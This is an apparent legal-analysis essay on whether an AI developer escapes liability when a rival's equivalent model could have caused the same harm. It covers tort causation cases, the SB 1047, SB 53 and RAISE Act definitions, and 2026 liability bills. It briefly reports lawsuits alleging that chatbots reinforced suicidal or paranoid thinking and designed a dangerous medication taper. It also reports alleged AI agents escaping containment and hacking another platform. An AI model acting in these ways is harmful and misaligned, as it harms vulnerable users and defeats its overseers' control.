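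### How "substantial factor" can lead back to the but-for test

Zenith could win or lose depending on whether the judge reads the jury the optional but-for sentence in California's standard instruction, even though the state's phrase "substantial factor" sounds like a test of contribution.

The Judicial Council of California tells judges in its notes to omit it for concurrent independent causes, meaning "multiple forces operating at the same time and independently", each sufficient to cause the harm. This exception fits criminals who run programs from both models at once. In a case about cigarettes and asbestos, a California appeals court held that the exception also extends to three or more causes if some combinations of them would have been enough.

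An unused model like Acme's is harder to fit in, because it wasn't operating at all. Zenith's lawyers would ask for the sentence and could cite *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 decision about a driver who broke both ankles in a crash. General Motors had evidence that the crash would have broken them even if the car had no defect. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse an instruction on that point.

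The victims could reply that the collision in *Soule* was violent enough to break the driver's ankles, whereas nobody attacked the grid with Acme's model. They could also point to courts that treat the first of two fires as the cause when the second reaches a house that has already burned down. But the notes on the instruction don't contain an exception for pre-emption, and a trial judge might follow them closely.

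Under a companion instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), a defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person or event was also a substantial factor. This helps the victims if Zenith blames the criminals, but not much if Zenith points to Acme, because Acme's unused model wasn't a factor in the blackout.

Other states have moved away from the phrase "substantial factor". Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, after the third Restatement dropped the phrase. Victims of a blackout in Massachusetts would need to persuade a court that pre-emption is one of the remaining exceptions.

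### A drug dealer and a crowd of offenders

In two 2014 cases, the US Supreme Court considered whether a cause must be necessary for a harm or need only contribute to it, and its answers differed. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to the death, but they couldn't say that Banka would have lived without it. In *Burrage v. United States*, the Court held that contribution was not enough under that statute. It left open what should happen if the drug would have been enough to kill by itself.

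*Paroline v. United States* concerned a woman whose uncle had abused her as a child and circulated images of the abuse. Doyle Paroline possessed two of them, and thousands of other people had copies too. She sought nearly $3.4 million from him for lost income and treatment. Her losses would have been about the same without Paroline, as they would have been without any other single offender. The Court nevertheless allowed restitution, in an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses. (Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 for such orders.)

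Wright and Puppe see *Paroline* as an imperfect use of the NESS idea and count *Burrage* among the decisions that wrongly require necessity. The Court was less comfortable with contribution than they are, and in *Paroline* it called alternative causal tests "a kind of legal fiction or construct".

Zenith resembles Burrage in that it supplied one product to a particular group, which used it in one disastrous event. But the other possible causes in *Burrage* were drugs already in Banka's body, not heroin he might have bought from another dealer. The Court therefore didn't decide how to treat a substitute supplier whom the user never approached. It was also interpreting a criminal statute with a very severe penalty, which is a good reason to demand more than contribution. There is less reason for that caution when victims only want compensation.

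The reasoning in *Paroline* fits the puzzle better than the facts of the case do. The Court did not want to turn away a victim merely because so many people had harmed her that no single one made the difference. Acme and Zenith both benefit from a similar argument, that neither company made the difference. But every offender in *Paroline* had added to the harm, and Acme hadn't if nobody used its model. A closer match would be a year of online fraud in which thousands of criminals use many different models, and each model contributes a small part of a victim's losses.

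Both decisions interpreted particular statutes, so a legislature can choose its own rule. Courts would probably apply the but-for test to a law that penalizes developers when a catastrophe "results from" their model. Legislators who want a broader rule have to say so, for instance by writing that a model need only "materially contribute" to the catastrophe.

### The criminal in between

Even if a court finds that Zenith's model contributed to the harm, Zenith can still argue at the proximate cause stage that the criminals' free choice relieves it of liability. According to Wright and Puppe, a later cause can relieve the defendant if it was highly unexpected, and the defendant is liable only for harm that comes from one of the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

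The Minnesota railway asked the judge to tell the jury that the weather relieved it of liability, because winds had reached 76 miles an hour on the day of the fire, after months of drought. Lees answered that strong winds were not uncommon in Minnesota and that the railway must have known drought would help a fire spread.

Zenith would be in a similar position if its own testers had warned before release that the model could attack a power grid. A grid attack would then be exactly the kind of harm a careful developer should have guarded against. Not knowing about the risk might not help Zenith either, because courts also ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Almost nobody would call the developer of payroll software careless because a customer might plan a blackout, so these limits again protect that developer.

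But a criminal, unlike a gust of wind, makes decisions, and courts are often reluctant to make a technology company pay for its users' decisions. In *Modisette v. Apple*, a 2018 case cited in the notes to California's instruction, a driver using Apple's video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple should have made the app unusable while driving. The appeals court ruled for Apple, partly because it considered the connection between the phone's design and the crash too remote. A court that can decide this about a distracted driver could decide the same about deliberate criminals. Victims would have to stress that the dangerous use of Zenith's model was writing the attack program itself, whereas Apple's app only distracted the driver.

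### Lawsuits against AI developers

The best-known lawsuits over deaths involving AI concern what chatbots wrote to their users. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the death.

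In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his suicide. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Among other defenses, it said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

That defense is also about what would have happened anyway, but it relies on an existing illness, whereas Zenith's relies on another wrongdoer. Under the but-for test, the family would have to show that he would probably have lived without ChatGPT. They would have to show less under NESS, because in Wright's account, information contributes to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in the decision's favor, even if there were other reasons. If he counted the chatbot's messages that way, the remaining question under Wright's limit would be whether his death was almost certain without anybody's wrongdoing.

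More cases followed in the fall of 2026. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new suits by state attorneys general that week and five by private plaintiffs. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families' cases as an ongoing test of whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

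The excuse that an equivalent model would have done the same is easier to imagine in some of these cases than in others. A teenager's long conversations with one chatbot would be difficult to recreate with another, but medical instructions would be easier to get elsewhere. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication before she died. A defendant in that position could try to show that a rival chatbot would have given her much the same schedule. On the contribution view, this would be irrelevant to causation if she followed ChatGPT's schedule.

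Lawsuits over violence also have to account for the person who committed it. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself. The estate has to connect the chatbot's replies to a killing her son committed, much as blackout victims would have to connect Zenith's program to the criminals who ran it.

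When an AI system acts without a criminal directing it, both of Zenith's arguments are much weaker. In November 2026, four organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI that July and hacked another company's platform. No human criminal chose that attack, and there is no obvious reason to think Google's agents would have carried it out if OpenAI's had stayed contained. The plaintiffs want an injunction rather than damages, so the court doesn't have to divide the cost of past attacks among the five companies.

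## How California and New York have since worded the test

A legislature can decide through its wording whether a rival's model excuses Zenith. California's legislature dropped the phrase "significantly more difficult" within seven weeks of Mowshowitz's post about Acme and Zenith. Since then, the California and New York legislatures have tried several replacements.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

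In early June 2024, SB 1047 briefly contained something close to the safe-model baseline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reproduced the wording as struck-out text in its analysis for a June 18 hearing. The definition of hazardous capability compared the harm with a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so only exempt covered models stayed in the comparison. If N was exempt and the Acme and Zenith models were not, both would have been compared with N and counted as hazardous. The wording was circular in the way described earlier, because a model qualified for an exemption by lacking a hazardous capability.

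The committee abolished the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before they had trained the model, a requirement the California Chamber of Commerce called a "perpetual catch-22". The committee also objected to the comparison, giving the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered this, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The example is a little strained, since one person with a knife could hardly do $500 million of damage, but the same problem arises with larger harms. An AI agent that wrecked a power station on its own would have fallen outside the definition if a human saboteur could have wrecked it as easily.

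According to the committee, the bill's author and sponsors had meant the comparison to cover only information easily found elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", meaning a listed catastrophe "caused or enabled by" a covered model. It kept one small part of the comparison, an exclusion for harm from information that a model outputs "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible."

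That exclusion could have revived the puzzle. Zenith could argue that its model's instructions are public because anyone can open an account with Acme and get the same ones, and Acme could argue the same about Zenith. The committee called its solution imperfect and noted a related gap, since information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

### The text that the governor vetoed

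The version that the legislature passed in August closed most of this gap. In the California State Senate's final print, a critical harm was one "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model, with three exclusions:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get "from sources other than a covered model" or a derivative of one;
- harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not "materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause it;
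- harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

Acme's model is a covered model, so Zenith could not have cited it as another source. But if a third company had trained an equivalent model for $90 million, below the bill's cost threshold, both Acme and Zenith could have cited that one.

The second exclusion addresses Charles Foster's case, in which somebody combines Developer A's safe model with Developer B's unsafe one. A could argue that its model only did supporting tasks and contributed nothing material to B's. Judging that argument would require deciding how much help is "material", a word the bill didn't define, but not whether N could have done those tasks as well.

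The drafters also excluded models that only run the hackers' payroll, at least for cyberattacks. The damage had to come from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," an attack on critical infrastructure. A model that writes the attack program probably meets that description.

Causation also mattered for civil penalties, which the Attorney General could seek for a violation that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. If Zenith's violation was a missing safeguard, and Acme had no safeguard either, the state would have faced the same obstacle as the victims, an 80% chance that the blackout would have happened anyway. The state could have avoided this argument by relying on the imminent threat instead, or by seeking only an injunction.

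Two other provisions bear on equivalent models. One required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that critical harms could be traced to the model responsible. That would have helped victims who didn't know which model the criminals had used, but not victims who knew it was Zenith's and were then told that Acme's would have worked as well. The other allowed a court deciding whether a developer had been careful to compare its safety protocol with those of developers with "comparably powerful models". Acme's conduct could therefore have helped Zenith a little if both had been equally lax, although the bill made this factor "relevant but not conclusive".

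### SB 53 and "materially contribute"

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model "will materially contribute to" a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

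- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model can "materially contribute" to a harm that didn't depend on it. The statute doesn't define the phrase. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form", but only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model".

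Suppose Acme's and Zenith's models can both guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, in detail that no website or library offers. Neither company can argue that the other's model already provides this, because the other's model is a foundation model. They can't rely on the $90 million rival either, because it is also a foundation model. A frontier model must have been trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, but a foundation model can be any size, as long as its developer trained it on broad data for general use.

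The drafters also dropped SB 1047's "ordinary person" and made the exclusion depend on the form of the information instead. Suppose the steps for making the weapon are scattered across thirty technical papers, and a model assembles them into one plain guide. Anyone can read the papers, but they probably aren't "substantially similar" to the guide, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. It would apply if the model merely repeated a guide already on a public website.

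SB 53 may not cover the case that started the argument, Mowshowitz's example of criminals using AI models to attack infrastructure. If the criminals direct the attack themselves, there is plenty of human oversight. A model that can only write attack programs for human hackers therefore poses no catastrophic risk under the statute, however good it is. It might pose one if the hackers could tell it to black out the region and then leave it to work alone.

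The $1 billion threshold applies to each incident separately. If criminals cause one $600 million blackout with Acme's model and another with Zenith's, the damage totals $1.2 billion, but neither incident exceeds the threshold. SB 1047's final text had a $500 million threshold and counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks." The per-incident limit matters less when a developer forecasts risk, since a model that could help cause a $600 million incident could perhaps help cause one twice as large.

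### What the exclusion costs

Leaving every foundation model out of the comparison settles the dispute between Acme and Zenith, but it also leaves out harmless models. Suppose the older model N has been free to download for two years and explains a certain laboratory technique as well as Acme's new model does. Acme's model adds nothing, yet the exclusion doesn't apply because N is a foundation model. The safe-model baseline would have kept N in the comparison.

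A supporter of the marginal view would find this wasteful, though SB 53 limits the waste. It requires a large developer to assess the risk and publish a summary, but doesn't forbid releasing the model. The same rule would have been harsher in SB 1047, which prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The exclusion also covers only information. If an AI agent attacks a grid on its own with a free hacking tool that any competent hacker could have run by hand, the risk still counts. Given the stabbing robot, this was presumably intentional. But nothing in the definition compares an autonomous attack with what people could have done without AI, so "materially contribute" is the only test of whether the AI made enough difference.

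The gap that the committee noticed in 2024 remains. Suppose a user asks Zenith's model for a weapon guide and posts the answer on a website. If "source" means the place where people find the guide, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion now protects both Acme and Zenith, even though Zenith's own model wrote the guide. If "source" means the origin of the information, the website doesn't count, but then a developer must work out whether a person or a model wrote each page it relies on, which is often impossible.

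The second reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, and under SB 53 courts must interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes. Under the first reading, the exclusion would also grow as more AI-written material appeared online, so each generation of models could make the next look less dangerous. Even so, a court could hesitate over a page that a chemist has checked and rewritten.

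### New York's three versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up with the same definition after starting with different wording. It first covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's creation, use, storage or release of a frontier model. An early print from the New York State Senate added that harm inflicted by a human counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it.

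New York's wording is worse for victims than SB 1047's original definition, which compared the harm with a world without "a covered model". New York's drafters asked what *this developer's* activities had changed. If the small group from the earlier example were building a chemical weapon instead of attacking a grid, with the same odds, Zenith's model would give it a 19% chance of success. But the group would have a 20% chance anyway with Acme's model, so Zenith has made nothing easier. Acme has raised the chance by only one percentage point over Zenith's model, which is hardly substantial.

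The phrase can also be read more broadly, as describing the help that the attackers actually received. People would normally say that a getaway driver made a robbery easier, even if another driver was free that night. On this reading, both developers could be responsible for the attacks that used their models. The print didn't specify which comparison to use.

The legislature passed a different condition in June 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, harm by a human counted only if all of these were true:

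- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

A court might read the but-for test into "substantial factor", which is the weakness described in the previous section. The third condition could reintroduce the test more directly. On the earlier figures, Zenith's missing safeguard would have prevented only about 20% of the attacks, because most of the groups it stopped would have succeeded with Acme's model. Zenith could argue that it could not have prevented the attack in question. The state could reply that a 20% reduction is at least mitigation, or that the condition concerns misuse of Zenith's model, which the safeguard would have cut by 70%.

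That version also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". If Acme's model was already on the market, Zenith might have argued that its own release created very little risk.

The legislature has since removed all of this wording. The act became law in December 2025, and an amendment to it became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *S08828* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the whole article and copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for information from a source other than a foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the new standard broad because it drops both "substantial factor" and "probable consequence". The amendment also removed the prohibition on deployment.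 The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Text | Main wording | Can Zenith point to Acme's equivalent model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | No, on the most natural reading |
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | The same, but exempt models stay in the comparison | Only if Acme's model is exempt |
| SB 1047, committee version, June 2024 | "caused or enabled", except through public information | Perhaps, if the criminals needed only information |
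| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | "caused or materially enabled", except through information available without covered models | No, but it could point to a model too cheap to be covered |
| SB 53, 2025 | "materially contribute", except through information available without foundation models | No |
| RAISE Act, early print | "substantially easier or more likely" | Probably |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "substantial factor", foreseeable and preventable | Perhaps |
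| RAISE Act, 2026 amendment | The same as SB 53 | No |

### Penalties without proof of harm

The definition matters less than it did in SB 1047 because SB 53 attaches lighter duties to it. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about the risks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

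Suppose Acme and Zenith both promise in their frameworks to test whether their models can attack a power grid on their own, and both skip the test. The state can penalize both before any attack occurs. Zenith can't defend itself by saying Acme's model is just as dangerous, because the violation is the skipped test. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act worked similarly. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post on LessWrong, observed that the state could have acted against a developer with inadequate precautions even if no critical harm had resulted.

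The old questions can return in two ways. One is through a developer's own framework, because SB 53 only requires the developer to describe its thresholds and precautions. If Acme's framework allows it to relax its safeguards when a rival releases an equally dangerous model, as some developers' policies do, Acme can relax them and still comply. It would have to publish and explain any material change to the framework within 30 days.

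The reporting duty also depends partly on causation. A critical safety incident includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and theft of a model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". A court that followed *Burrage* would read those words as a but-for test. If thieves used Zenith's stolen model to kill someone and could have used Acme's instead, Zenith might argue that it had nothing to report. This would be a bold argument, since the statute requires only a report.

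New York's penalties are similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted frontier AI legislation, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes annual outside audits as the bill's main innovation.

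One reason to prefer duties of this kind is Ramakrishnan's argument that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate their models' risks properly. Illinois's audits come closer to that than SB 53, which encourages checks on a developer's work only by having the developer describe its use of third parties.

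Victims of a blackout can't recover damages under any of these statutes. New York's and Illinois's give them no right to sue for violations, and California's reserves its penalties for the Attorney General. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other legal claims intact, so victims would have to sue under ordinary tort law, which applies the but-for test. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That lets Zenith make the argument but doesn't mean it should win. Zenith's usual excuse is that Acme's model would have done the same, not that Acme was responsible.

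California's SB 53 does contain a detailed causation rule, but it applies to whistleblower retaliation claims. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that their protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

A rule like this would work well in the case of Acme and Zenith. Victims would have to show that Zenith's model contributed to the blackout, and they might be able to prove this with its logs. Zenith would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the blackout would have happened anyway, and a 72% chance might well not meet that standard. Even if it did, Acme's careless release would hardly count as a legitimate reason.

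### Liability bills in 2026

Several bills and drafts address liability directly, and their wording on causation varies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3444, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by its model if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms". PPC Land reported in *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) that OpenAI supported the bill. On May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, the last action recorded on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

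In SB 1047, the broad wording "materially enabled" increased the number of harms a developer had to worry about, but in this bill it increases the number for which a developer is protected. The exception for reckless developers uses only the word "cause". If Zenith had recklessly released a model that criminals used for a weapon, it could argue that the exception didn't apply because it had merely enabled the attack, or because the attack would have happened anyway with Acme's model. A court might reject that reading, but the drafters could have prevented it by repeating "or materially enable".

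Other bills treat AI systems as products. The federal AI LEAD Act, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would require a claimant suing over inadequate warnings to show that the developer's carelessness was "a proximate cause of harm". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would make a company that deploys an AI system liable as a developer if the company's deliberate misuse of the system was "the proximate cause". Unlike "the", which suggests a single cause, "a" allows for several. But proximate cause normally includes cause in fact, so under either wording Zenith could still argue that the harm would have happened without its model because Acme's was available.

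Members of Congress made further proposals in the fall. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Blackout victims are third parties, since they never used Zenith's model, but easier access to court would help them only if the causation rule allowed them to win. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties for civil and criminal liability, covering both makers and users, when people misuse advanced models.

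The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is the most demanding text. It would impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for catastrophic harm "caused by" a frontier model. A significant disruption of critical infrastructure counts as catastrophic harm regardless of cost, so the $600 million blackout would qualify. The victims would not have to identify a missing safeguard or show that Zenith should have known better.

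They would still have to prove causation, and the bill doesn't define "caused by". If a court applied the but-for test, it would consider what would have happened without Zenith's model at all, find a 72% chance that the criminals would have succeeded with Acme's, and rule for Zenith. Strict liability removes the dispute about fault, but a developer could still argue that an equivalent model was available.

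The bill would, however, make everyone in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole loss, including the developer of a base model that another company modified. Acme would be part of Zenith's chain if Zenith had trained its model on the outputs of Acme's model, a technique called distillation. If the two companies had built their models independently, Acme would owe nothing for an attack that used Zenith's model.

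## The view that developers should share the liability

None of those bills would make Acme pay for an attack that used a model Zenith had built independently. In cases about other products, courts have occasionally made each company that might have supplied the product pay part of the loss when victims couldn't prove whose product had injured them.

The case for sharing liability starts with the role of luck in deciding who pays. If Acme and Zenith both carelessly release models that can black out a grid, the two companies create much the same danger, and criminals may choose between the models on price or habit. It seems arbitrary for one company to owe $600 million and the other nothing, and worse for the victims to bear the loss because each company can point to the other. Sharing also gives every developer a reason to be careful, since each expects to pay part of the damages for any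 harm. The obvious objection is that a company may pay for harm its own product didn't cause.

### Two careless hunters

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Tice and Simonson. When a bird flew up, both men fired toward Summers from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Both men had 12-gauge shotguns and the same size of shot, so nobody could tell who had fired the pellet that did most of the damage. Under the usual rule, Summers would have lost to both men because he could show only a 50% chance that each one had fired it.

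In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the two defendants. It explained, "If one can escape the other may also and plaintiff is remediless." Both men had been careless, so each had "to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and they could settle between themselves who paid what.

Blackout victims may know that the criminals used either Acme's model or Zenith's but not which. The reversed burden helps them only when nobody has good evidence about whether the criminals would have succeeded with the other model, because the doubt then counts against the developers. But if there is such evidence, like the earlier estimate of 72%, Zenith can argue that even if the criminals used its model, they would probably have succeeded with Acme's. Acme can argue the same. If the court applies the but-for test,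 both developers avoid liability. Tice couldn't argue this, because if he fired the pellet that hit Summers in the eye, the eye would have been fine without his shot.

### Drug makers and gun makers

Reversing the burden of proof is harder to justify with many defendants. From 1947 to 1971, American companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer or precancerous growths at least ten years later. By then, few could find out who had made their mothers' pills. One daughter, Judith Sindell, sued several makers, but about 200 companies had sold the drug with the same formula. It was quite possible that none of the companies she sued had made the pills that injured her.

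In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority of the Supreme Court of California based each company's payment on its sales. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug DES, each pays a percentage of her loss equal to its market share, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. The majority reasoned that over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the damage its own pills had done. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay although it was "much more likely than not that it played no role whatever".

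The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). It used shares of the national market, partly because Californians had spent years trying to measure shares of smaller markets. Each company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay for the risk it had created for the public, even if it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. Chief Judge Wachtler thought it would be a "windfall" for a company to escape liability because its pills were easier to recognize. But a plaintiff couldn't collect one company's share from another, so she would receive less than her full loss if some makers had gone out of business.

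Of these decisions, *Hymowitz* comes closest to a rule for Acme and Zenith, because a company's payment under it doesn't depend on whose product did the damage. But Wachtler applied it only where nobody could identify the maker, and called the DES situation "a singular case".

The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, refused to extend the rule to guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). The plaintiffs argued that manufacturers had marketed handguns so carelessly that many reached criminals. A federal jury had awarded about $4 million to Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot, and his mother. The trial court had held three manufacturers liable in proportion to their shares of the national handgun market, so Beretta, with 6.03%, owed $241,000. The appeals judges objected that guns aren't identical and that investigators can often identify the maker. More importantly, they said, the companies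 had marketed their guns in different ways, so a large seller hadn't necessarily created more risk than a small one. They added that missing evidence doesn't by itself justify using market shares.

The judges also held that the manufacturers owed these victims no duty of care, partly because the guns passed through distributors, dealers and often thieves before the shooting. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is much closer to the criminal than a gun maker is, because it receives each request and can refuse it. A developer that publishes its model's weights has less control and looks more like the gun makers.

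In *Beyond Market Share Liability*, Rostron (2004) criticized courts for limiting market share liability to very few products by insisting that the products be perfectly interchangeable. He proposed making liability proportional to risk when products differ.

### Asbestos in England

English judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), three men had each breathed asbestos dust at more than one workplace. Scientists couldn't tell at which workplace a man had breathed the dust that made him ill. The but-for test therefore failed against each company responsible for the exposure, and a lower court rejected all three claims, but the House of Lords allowed them.

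The House of Lords later decided that each company owed only a share of the damages. According to *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*, a note by the law firm CMS, Lord Hoffmann suggested dividing the damages according to how long each company had exposed the victim, adjusted for the intensity of the exposure and the type of asbestos. In 2006, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim can recover the whole loss from any company that wrongfully and materially increased the risk.

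That increase can be fairly small. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Enid Costello had breathed only 18% more dust because of Greif than she would have from the general atmosphere alone. If risk is proportional to exposure, the chance that Greif's dust caused her illness was 18/118, or about 15%. Greif argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure, which would have put that chance above 50%. The judges rejected the argument.

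The English rule might not help blackout victims, even though a 15% chance is less than the 28% chance, in the earlier example, that a blackout would not have happened without Zenith's model. Asbestos fibers add up, so each company's dust increases the danger whatever the others do, but interchangeable models mostly replace one another. Once Acme's model gives a group a 20% chance of success, Zenith's 19% model adds nothing, and Zenith could deny that it had materially increased the risk. The victims would need the court to compare the danger with what it would have been without either model.

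### Whether AI models meet the conditions

These judges looked for roughly the same three conditions before relaxing the usual rule: the defendants had created the same kind of risk, all were at fault, and nobody could find out which one had caused the damage.

Acme's and Zenith's models are similarly capable, but the danger also depends on safeguards, who can get access, and whether anyone watches for misuse. If Acme's safeguard stops 70% of attackers and Zenith has none, but they have equal market shares, dividing liability by market share would charge them equally for very different risks. Several hosting companies running the same open-weight model might be a closer match for DES, because they supply an identical product.

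The condition about fault also fails if Acme took reasonable care and Zenith didn't. *Summers* would then no longer apply, because both hunters in that case had been careless. The victims would have to prove that the criminals used Zenith's model.

The most serious mismatch is that all these rules help a victim who doesn't know whose product did the damage, whereas in the main version of the puzzle everybody knows from Zenith's logs that its model wrote the attack program. Zenith's defense is that Acme's model would have done just as well, and dividing liability by market share doesn't address that.

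The DES cases do offer victims some indirect help. Pharmacists usually filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had on hand, so a mother who didn't get one company's pills would probably have got another's. Yet the judges assumed that a daughter who could identify the maker of her mother's pills had an ordinary claim against it, and they didn't treat the availability of a rival's identical pills as an excuse.

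### How often the model will be unknown

Whether investigators can identify the model depends largely on how the criminals got access to it. If they used Zenith's own service, its logs may show their requests, though investigators would still have to connect an account, possibly a stolen one, to the attack. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs. If they bought access from a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account, and the reseller may have lied about which model it was selling. They might also have used a distilled copy of another model. Even if investigators identified the copy, it would still be unclear whether the original developer should pay.

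The rule in *Summers* was for a pellet that could have come from only one gun, but several models can contribute to the same attack. If investigators know that Acme's model found the flaw and Zenith's wrote the program, they don't have to choose between them.

SB 1047's duty to make harms traceable to the model responsible might have made that model easier to identify. A developer might have met this duty with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the words the model selects. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can change how it selects words, and so remove many of these patterns.

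According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version also required operators of large computing clusters to keep, for seven years, the internet addresses of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. These records would have helped show who had built a model rather than who had used it to attack a grid.

### Recognizing a model by its output

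Investigators without logs or a watermark might still recognize a model by its style. Researchers test this by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts or code by source, on examples from known models. Under good conditions, the classifier is very accurate. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier research that distinguished five chat systems with 97.1% accuracy, and with 88.9% accuracy after the words were shuffled.

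Code is more relevant to an attack on a grid. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tested whether classifiers could identify which model wrote a C program. A later study of JavaScript, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), reports 94.5% accuracy for C code from five leading models, which means about one program in eighteen was misattributed. It also warns that identification may become harder if models become more alike.

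Attempts to identify which model wrote an answer are less accurate when somebody disguises the output. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, so random guessing would identify the right model 12.5% of the time.

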